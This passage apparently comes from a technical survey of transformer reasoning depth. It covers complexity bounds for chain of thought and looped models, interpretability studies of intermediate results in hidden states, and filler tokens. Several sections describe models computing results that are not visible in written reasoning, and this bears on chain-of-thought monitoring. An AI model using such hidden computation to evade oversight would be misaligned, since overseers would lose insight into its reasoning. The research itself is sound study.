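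### Written steps compared with loops

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare how many chain-of-thought steps and how many latent-thought loops the same task takes. They use "latent thought" to mean reasoning in hidden states, either in a looped transformer or in a model that feeds its last hidden state back in place of a token.

A graph can represent a task, with each node standing for a small calculation and arrows showing which results it needs. A model with chain of thought can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of tokens it writes is proportional to the graph's size. A looped model can compute all the nodes at one level together, so its number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth. Combining eight swaps in pairs takes seven merges in three levels. Combining 1,000 swaps takes 999 merges in ten levels,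 so a looped model needs about ten loops, while a model that writes out each merge needs about 999 tokens.

The looped model must be large enough to do all the merges of a level at once, and in Xu and Sato's construction its number of parameters grows with the size of the graph. The model with chain of thought doesn't have to grow this way, because it reuses the same calculation for one node after another.

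Xu and Sato then turn this into a statement about classes. TC$^k$ is defined like TC⁰, except that the depth can grow with $(\log n)^k$. For log-precision models with a polynomial width,

$$\mathrm{Loop}[(\log n)^k] = \mathrm{TC}^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CoT}[(\log n)^k] \subseteq \mathrm{TC}^{k-1}$$

where the brackets give the number of loops or written steps. With $k = 1$, logarithmically many loops reach TC¹, which contains NC¹ and so the swap task, while the same number of written steps stays in TC⁰. For $k = 2$, the proof cuts the $(\log n)^2$ written steps into $\log n$ blocks of $\log n$ steps each. Each block needs only constant depth, by the same result as before, so the whole chain needs depth $\log n$, which is TC¹. In an earlier comparison, *To CoT or To Loop* (2025), the example for $k = 1$ is the network task, which looped models can solve with $\log n$ loops.

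Loops don't always take less compute, because each one recomputes every position, while a written step computes one new column and reads the rest from the KV cache. Xu and Sato still consider the comparison fair in terms of waiting time, because reading the cache leaves much of the hardware idle and a loop keeps it busy. Their proofs also allow a different model for every input length, whereas a developer trains one model for all lengths.

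Chain of thought has its own advantage, which comes from choosing tokens at random rather than from depth. By sampling many times, a model can estimate how many solutions a set of constraints has when an exact count would take far too long. Xu and Sato prove, again under standard assumptions, that chain of thought can do this for some problems that deterministic latent thought can't solve.

### How far these results reach

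The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't predict failure on the swap task at any length that current models can read, since 20 layers are enough for a million swaps. Models in the same complexity class can also differ in ways that matter a great deal in practice. A 32-layer model that writes ten tokens is still in TC⁰, but its longest path grows from 32 layer steps to about 320.

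They also concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, and training may never find those weights. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories, including TC⁰, with results from small transformers trained on single tasks and from large pretrained models. No theory fitted all the results. Tasks that a theory classed as hard usually were, but tasks it classed as easy often turned out to be hard too. Parity is easy for threshold circuits, yet the small transformers couldn't fit even their training data for it. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that training is the obstacle, since a model that lacks a general method can often still memorize its examples. The same obstacle may explain why the GPT-2 model that Lin and colleagues trained did badly on variable chains with sign flips, because working out each number's final sign is a Parity problem.

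Other experiments fit the theory better. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the depth transformers needed to learn regular languages closely matched the calculated depth. Li and co-authors found that writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on composing rearrangements, repeated squaring and the circuit value problem, especially in models with few layers. The theory seems to be a good guide to which tasks benefit from more depth, but a poor guide to whether a particular model will learn a method its layers allow.

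The TC⁰ bound, the power of $T$ written steps and the match between loops and TC$^k$ are all proved. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can track swaps at every length depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they were equal, constant-depth circuits for the swap task would exist. The advantage of loops over written steps depends on similar assumptions about larger classes.

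With constant precision, the claim about swaps can be proved without a conjecture. Such transformers are limited to AC⁰, which can't solve Parity, and tracking swaps includes Parity as a special case: if the first two balls are swapped once for every 1, they end up reversed exactly when the number of ones is odd. Real models do use a fixed number of bits per number, but AC⁰ understates what they can do at practical lengths. AC⁰ circuits can't decide whether most bits in a string are ones, yet the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned this task and could do it on longer strings than they had seen.

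Whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹ apparently remained open in the autumn of 2026, even as AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory. In October, Altabaa and colleagues still treated the difference as a conjecture. A proof would have to show that a specific function has no small circuits of a certain kind. In November, *Efficient adversaries* (2026) called proving such bounds for explicit functions a central open problem. Later that month, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

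Experts disagree about how long such questions will stay open. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), on 25 November, that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A week later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he didn't expect to see one in his lifetime. The advantage of chain of thought in estimating solution counts depends on P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, an ordinary computer could make these estimates efficiently without randomness. The theorems about depth don't depend on P ≠ NP.

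Some transformer results assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture that could turn out to be false. Many theorems used to assume another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis in late October with a faster algorithm. The transformer results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

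## Intermediate results inside a single forward pass

The theorems about depth do not show how trained models work through several steps. To find out, researchers look for intermediate results in the hidden states of models that answer without writing any reasoning. Many studies use multi-hop questions, where one fact is needed to look up another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. If it does this without writing "Texas", it has to keep that result in its hidden states until the second lookup.

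### A result as a direction in the residual stream

According to a common hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions. A direction is a fixed vector, and a layer records a concept by adding some multiple of that vector to the residual stream. Near the end of the Dallas question, the hidden state might be

$$h = 3\,v_{\text{Texas}} + 2\,v_{\text{capital}} + \dots$$

where the dots stand for many other concepts. A later layer can detect Texas by taking the dot product of $h$ with a vector close to $v_{\text{Texas}}$. The other concepts hardly affect the result if their directions are nearly perpendicular to that one. What layer 10 records about Texas normally stays in the residual stream, so layer 20 can still read it.

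The simplest way to decode a hidden state into words is the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the top layer. A high score for "Texas" suggests that the state contains information about Texas, but the model may not use it to answer. To test whether it does, researchers remove the "Texas" direction from the state or use activation patching, as Lin and colleagues did with the variable chains.

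### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active on any one text. Many of the features correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given question, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer. They then kept the strongest connections and grouped features with similar meanings to produce a diagram they call an attribution graph.

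In the graph for this question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for "capital" together activated features that make the model say "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas.

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas question with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the second lookup must have used the stored state.

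This example is a hand-picked success, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But later work found the same intermediate step more widely. *ADAG* (2026) traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Changing the activity of most groups of components barely affected the answer, but changing the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93% probability. The model apparently output the result of the first lookup instead of using it for the second.

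*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated the grouping and applied it to 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate result and half with a country. The method found a group for the intermediate result in 97 of the questions. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it, even on questions the model had got wrong. Some failures may therefore happen because the intermediate result is too weak in the hidden state.

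### When the first answer comes too late

A first result can also appear in too late a layer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this problem in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires finding John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still said "Yoko Ono" after they deleted "Imagine" or "the performer of". They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

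To decode a hidden state, the researchers used a second prompt that contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's hidden state with the one they wanted to decode and let the model continue the text. If the model then described John Lennon, they concluded that the hidden state represented him.

On the questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the first answer became readable around layer 9 on average, at the last token of "Imagine". The final answer became readable around layer 13 or 14, at the last token of the prompt. Between those layers, attention carried information from the first position to the second. Across the six models, Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 71% to 97% of cases. They could decode the first answer in only 41% to 78% of cases, so either the method misses many answers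 or the models sometimes reach the final answer another way.

They then used a method they call back-patching to test whether the model failed because too few layers remained. They recorded the hidden state at one position after a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same position. The model then continued as usual, so the recorded state passed through some of the layers a second time.

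| Model | Layers | First answer readable: correct questions | First answer readable: failed questions | Failures corrected at the end of the first hop | Failures corrected at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
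| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The 66% is an upper estimate. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, so some corrections may be luck. Nobody could know in advance which layers to choose, either. Biran and colleagues don't consider back-patching a practical way to answer questions, and expect chain of thought to work far better.

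The direct evidence that the first answer appears late is also mixed. It appeared later for failed questions in four of the six models, and by more than two layers in only two of them. Back-patching does show that the models could often have found the answer if a late state had passed through the earlier layers again.

### Why the order of stored facts matters

A back-patched state has more layers left to pass through, and it also gains access to facts that may be stored only in the lower layers. A layer can look up only the facts that its own weights contain. Suppose a model stores Lennon's marriage in layers 5 to 10. It can then name his spouse when asked directly. But if it identifies Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" only at layer 12, those layers have already run, and the model fails to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" even though it can answer each half of the question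 separately.

To answer two-hop questions in general, a model needs facts in early layers for the first lookup and in later layers for the second. Lennon's marriage is the first lookup in a question about the birthplace of his spouse but can be the second in other questions, so the model may need two copies of that fact. A three-hop question needs three facts in successively later layers. Tirosh and colleagues cite the back-patching result as a reason to feed states from late layers back into early ones. A looped transformer could also reuse a single copy of a fact, because it runs the same weights again.

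The requirement is weaker when the prompt states the facts. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025) analyses prompts made of links such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". Different positions can join neighbouring links at the same time, much like the swap tree, and each hidden state can hold several items in separate directions. Under the paper's rules for how attention passes information, $L$ attention layers can chain between $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$ links, or four to nine with three layers. In experiments, three-layer models needed large hidden states to do this. Stored facts don't allow the same shortcut, because a model must identify Lennon before it can look up his spouse.

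### The Jacobian lens

Newer models can take several reasoning steps without writing them out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 two-hop questions, and the model answered nearly all of them correctly without chain of thought. The paper introduces a new way to decode hidden states, which was used to find the intermediate results.

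The logit lens treats all layers as if they used the same directions as the top layer. This works well near the top but poorly further down. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how each layer's directions affect the top layer. If the hidden state at position $t$ changes slightly after layer $l$, the top-layer states at position $t$ and at later positions change too. A matrix called the Jacobian gives the size of each of these changes per unit of change in each entry of the original state. The researchers averaged the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

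$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{top},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

To decode a state $h_l$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, with $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The output is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The averaging removes most effects that depend on a particular text. At every layer, the method assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the vectors that combine a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

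An earlier method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found it less useful for finding intermediate results, because it tended to skip them and give the final answer.

### The band of middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens produced mostly noise in about the first 38% of Sonnet 4.5's layers. From there to about 92% of the way through the model, it produced concepts relevant to the task that often persisted from one token to the next. In the remaining layers, it mainly gave the next token. The researchers call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many otherwise separate processes.

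They also tested the lower boundary without the lens, by filling the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' embeddings. As the proportions of the blend changed, the hidden state in the early layers changed gradually. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may still contain intermediate results that the lens can't read. In the older models that Biran and colleagues studied, the first answer became readable 14% to 34% of the way through the layers on questions the model answered correctly. Their method also found names in early layers where projecting the state onto the vocabulary did not.

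### Swapping and removing a stored result

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the hidden state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On the 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

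Swaps of the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier, at the median, than swaps of the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were the case, both kinds of swap should begin to work at the same depth.

Another test used 90 two-hop questions. For each intermediate result, the researchers estimated a direction without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space accounted for only 10% to 15% of this estimate's variance. Swapping the part in the J-space changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they kept the second swap from changing the J-space, its success rate fell to 6%. Later layers seem to mainly use the part of the vector in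 the J-space.

The same stored result can serve several kinds of lookup. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives an example in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps worked less consistently in the full test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

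Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions to nearly zero but hardly changed multiple-choice answers or sentiment judgements. On mathematical word problems, the removal did much less damage if the model wrote out its steps. They suggest that the written text stored results the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

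Some tasks use information that these directions don't carry. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", Sonnet 4.5 identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The J-space also holds little at once. About 25 directions were active at a typical position in the middle layers, and they explained less than 10% of the variance in the hidden states. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of the words at any position across the whole band of layers, and one or two at any single layer.

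### What the commentators accept and dispute

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was convinced that models keep intermediate variables in a kind of working memory during a forward pass. Nanda was less sure about some details of this memory, and regards the lens as an approximate way to read it.

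Nanda also considered whether a two-hop question really needs two steps. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the word "champagne" might activate a general French direction and "capital city" another direction, and their sum might already point to Paris, so the model would not need to find France first. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the country works at an earlier depth than swapping the answer.

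Nanda and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They found a similar but less distinct band of middle layers, and reproduced the tests in which a concept appears in a different language from the text. But on two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. Tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed altogether, which Nanda attributes to experimental error or a weaker model. The evidence that intermediate results cause later ones is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

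Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that models can report some of their internal representations and use them in reasoning. They doubt that the study has established a single shared workspace, since separate mechanisms could make different concepts available. They also point out that the lens has one direction per vocabulary token, but a model's concepts may not match its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, and that monitoring it wouldn't catch every harmful plan.

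Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, called the study a landmark but noted that a transformer's forward pass lacks an important feature of the brain, the feedback loops that can sustain and develop a thought. They added that successive layers could partly imitate these loops.

### New steps or a better version of the same answer

A model may use many of its layers to strengthen or refine a result it already has, rather than to compute a new step.

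An arithmetic problem shows signs of both sequential and parallel computation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it solved without writing any steps. In the lens output, 21 reached the top rank at about 71% of the depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the values affected the answer at these depths. But the ranks of all three numbers had been rising together since the start of the middle band, so the model seems to have developed several candidates at once before settling them in order. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, so the eight-point gap spans just two samples. Nanda cautions that the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

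Results from the older LLaMA models suggest that a deeper model doesn't necessarily use its extra layers for extra steps. On questions answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could read the first answer at 28% of the depth in the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B and at 34% in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B. The final answer became readable at 42% in the 8B model and 38% in the 70B. Where they could identify a feed-forward block that first ranked the predicted word above all others, that block was on average at 87% of the depth in the 8B model and 85% in the 70B.

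The final answer first became readable around layer 14 in the smaller model and around layer 31 in the larger one, so the larger model spread the same two lookups over more layers. In both models, more than half the layers came after the answer was first readable, and at least some of them turned that answer into the next token. Two-hop questions require only two lookups, so these averages don't show how many the larger model could do on a harder question.

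## Storage across positions: cached states, filler tokens and written text

A model that answers a two-hop question at once has to keep the intermediate result in its hidden states. In a longer text, it can also leave a result at one position for later positions to use. A standard transformer has three places for this:

| Place | What the model stores | Which layers can read it at later positions | Added serial depth |
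|---|---|---|---|
| Cache entries of ordinary tokens | keys and values, layer by layer | for a result from layer $l$, only layers above $l$ | none |
| Cache entries of filler tokens | keys and values at extra positions | for a result from layer $l$, only layers above $l$ | none |
| Written text | a token that expresses the result | every layer, from layer 1 up | up to one full stack of layers per token |

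Wang and colleagues call the results in the cache depth-frozen, because they never move down to a lower layer.

### Preparing for later tokens

The output at each position predicts only the next token, but training also rewards computation that helps further on. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. All positions share the same weights $\theta$, so the gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes them, is

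$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while the terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes there in ways that improve later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used this split to test two explanations of why earlier hidden states contain information about later tokens. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at a later position. In the second, which they call breadcrumbs, whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to help later on. They trained some models with only the $j = i$ terms, which they called myopic training. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, so the gap in performance between a myopic model and an ordinary one shows how much pre-caching matters.

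They first built a task that requires preparation. Each position receives a random number $x$ and a switch. The model should return $x$ if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing $\sin(10x)$ for the current number doesn't help with the current answer, but it lets a two-layer model compute one sine per position in layer 1 and add up ten of them in layer 2. If layer 1 doesn't compute the sines in advance, layer 2 has to compute all ten at once.

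The ordinary model learned to compute sines before they were needed. Linear decoders could recover the sine of the current number after layer 1 and the earlier sines after layer 2. With the switch on 30% of the time, the model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The ordinary model still learned to compute sines in advance when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about 90% of them were then never needed.

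On ordinary language, by contrast, a small GPT-2 did almost as well with myopic training (a loss of 3.40) as with ordinary training (3.28). A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Most of the useful information in this model's earlier states was therefore a by-product. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, and the texts tested were only 64 tokens long, so pre-caching may matter much more today.

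A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also supports the view that information about later tokens is largely a by-product of predicting the next one. It trained linear decoders to predict tokens several positions ahead from a hidden state. The decoders relied more on features that help predict the next token than on features the model had learned for the sake of later positions. How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held a good deal of information about later steps.

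### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme in advance. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to it also changed. Intervening at other positions had no effect, so later positions must have read the rhyme from the line break's cached states.

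The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines then ended with the matching word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the hidden states at the ends of lines. They then added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at a single position near the end of a new first line. This changed the ending of one Gemma 2 9B couplet from "sing" to "a golden light". Across the models, the second line ended with the new rhyme about as often as it ended with the correct rhyme without the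 change.

Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. They removed the last word of each generated second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first line. In every model, the completions belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Since the tested models include several from the Qwen3 family, Nanda's failure to find planned rhymes in Qwen 3.6 27B may be due to the method.

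These interventions show that later words depend on a rhyme stored at the end of the previous line. They don't establish whether this is pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense, because the stored rhyme also helps to predict the next word. A line that will end in "rabbit" is likely to begin differently from one that will end in "habit".

### Early tests of filler tokens

At an ordinary token, the model has to predict the next word as well as prepare for later ones. A filler token, such as a dot, adds a position where the model can use most of the computation to prepare for later words.

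Early language models gained nothing from filler tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recount that Lanham and colleagues saw no benefit in 2023 when they replaced a commercial model's reasoning with dots. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that the transformer architecture allows computation at the dots. Small transformers could learn to do it, but only after training on worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

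Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters with a pause token. They added several pauses after the prompt and ignored the model's outputs until the last pause. With ten pauses after a prompt of $K$ tokens, the model could use $K + 10$ hidden vectors per layer before answering. According to Brauer and colleagues, this improved results on many benchmarks when the pauses were present from the start of training, but results were mixed when the pauses were added only in fine-tuning.

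Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiment shows why a model might learn to use such positions. They trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, some padded with zeros to a length of ten. With the padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% accuracy on five-digit problems, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting the next zero takes almost no computation, so a model can learn to do other computation at those positions only through its effect on later losses.

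### Filler tokens in recent models

Many newer models benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer immediately and either added a line that counted up to 100 or 300 or repeated the problem five or ten times. One test had 907 mostly easy competition problems, and the other had generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The table gives accuracy for five of the models:

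| Model | Competition: plain | Counting | Repeats | Arithmetic: plain | Counting | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53% | 54% | 53% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 29% | 31% | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 33% | 36% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 14% |

Opus 4.5 gained about as much from filler made of dots or lorem ipsum as from counting. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain, so the ability existed well over a year before this test.

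A reader suggested that the prompt might just make the model expect that a correct answer was possible. To test this, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but left it out, and accuracy stayed at 46%. Accuracy rose to 51% when the filler was included but described as a distraction, so the gain came from the tokens and depended little on how the prompt described them.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, later tested 13 models on similar arithmetic and on four-digit multiplication. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's result, and from 72% to 82% on multiplication. Opus 4.6 rose from 62% to 92% on arithmetic, but the researchers warn that this result may be distorted because they couldn't set the beginning of its reply the way they did for most other models.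 GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. GPT-5.5 already solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

### What the model stores at the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied what two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at filler positions. One task was to recall two numbers and add them, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Another was to solve a chain of equations with all the numbers given in the prompt. On the equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains on the addition task were smaller. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

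With filler present, the position that produces the answer attended less to the question and more to the dots, which themselves attended to the question. The logit lens showed the first atomic number at early filler positions and the second at later ones. On problems the model solved, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model failed, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing.

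To test whether the answer depended on these states, Brauer and colleagues replaced the cache entries at the dots with entries from a run on a different question. In a simpler task with one fact, where the two questions added the same number to different facts, this replacement raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

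For two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. The models evidently stored particular results at particular dots and used them for the answer.

Some gains from filler tokens must have a cause other than computation at the filler positions. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions couldn't have computed anything about the question. The filler still helped Qwen3-235B. The researchers suggest that it may have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of other tokens.

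Filler can also reduce accuracy by changing how the model responds. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, Qwen3.5-397B often did not keep to the short answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication fell to almost zero.

### More room but no longer chains

Suppose a model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). If it looks up both at the last position, the same feed-forward blocks have to handle both lookups, and the same vector has to hold both results. With dots, the model can look up 74 in one column and 6 in another, then collect and add them at the last position. Both lookups use the same layers, so the dots don't lengthen the longest path through the grid. Dots therefore can't help the four-layer model finish its chain of variables, and they can't take a fixed-depth transformer out of TC⁰.

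Filler still helped with the chain of equations, where each step needs the previous one. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, enough in principle for a chain of four steps. The difficulty may have been doing each calculation accurately within one column. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with and without dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. Greenblatt likewise concludes that filler can help with very serial problems even though it can't overcome the limit set by the number of layers.

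This also holds if the model writes the filler itself. After being told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced its own dots or numbers in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to as much as 46%. Each generated token links the top of one column to the bottom of the next, but the link carries no result if the model writes "1 2 3" regardless of what it has computed. Tokens that are meaningless to people can still carry results if which tokens the model writes depends on what it has computed. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to use a short sequence of such abstract tokens in place of written reasoning.

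### Repeated prompts

Repeating a question gives the model more columns, as filler does, and also gives tokens in the second copy access to the whole question. If a prompt lists ten facts and then asks about one, the model processes the first copy of the facts without access to the question, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. In the second copy, the columns for the facts can attend to the question in the first. Repetition may therefore help weaker models that can't use empty positions, such as Qwen3 235B on the competition problems.

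*Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated questions in three question-answering datasets and found no change in accuracy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), however, reported significant gains in 47 of 70 comparisons across Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, and no significant losses. Greenblatt notes that these models had their reasoning mode switched off but could still write something before the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about computation in hidden states than the tests with immediate answers.

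Repetition costs little time, since the model processes all the copies together during prefill, but like filler it adds no serial depth.

### Writing a result down

Written text does add depth, because a sampled token is fed back in at row 0. If the model writes "74" before it looks up carbon, layer 1 can read the number from then on, and the model can use all its layers for the next step.

Brauer and colleagues' experiment with equations showed a difference between written reasoning and filler. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable in the hidden states just before the position where the model wrote it. With dots as filler, the whole chain of values appeared in order of depth, as it did in a single pass without extra tokens. The comparison covers one task, but the results match the paths that the architecture allows.

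On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 solved 45% with an immediate answer and 51% after counting to 300. Counting to 3,000 brought no further gain (50%). With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 91%. Written reasoning also adds positions, but the filler results suggest that positions alone account for only a small part of its advantage. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the content of the text for much of its computation on problems it can't solve in one pass.

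### Editing the chain of thought

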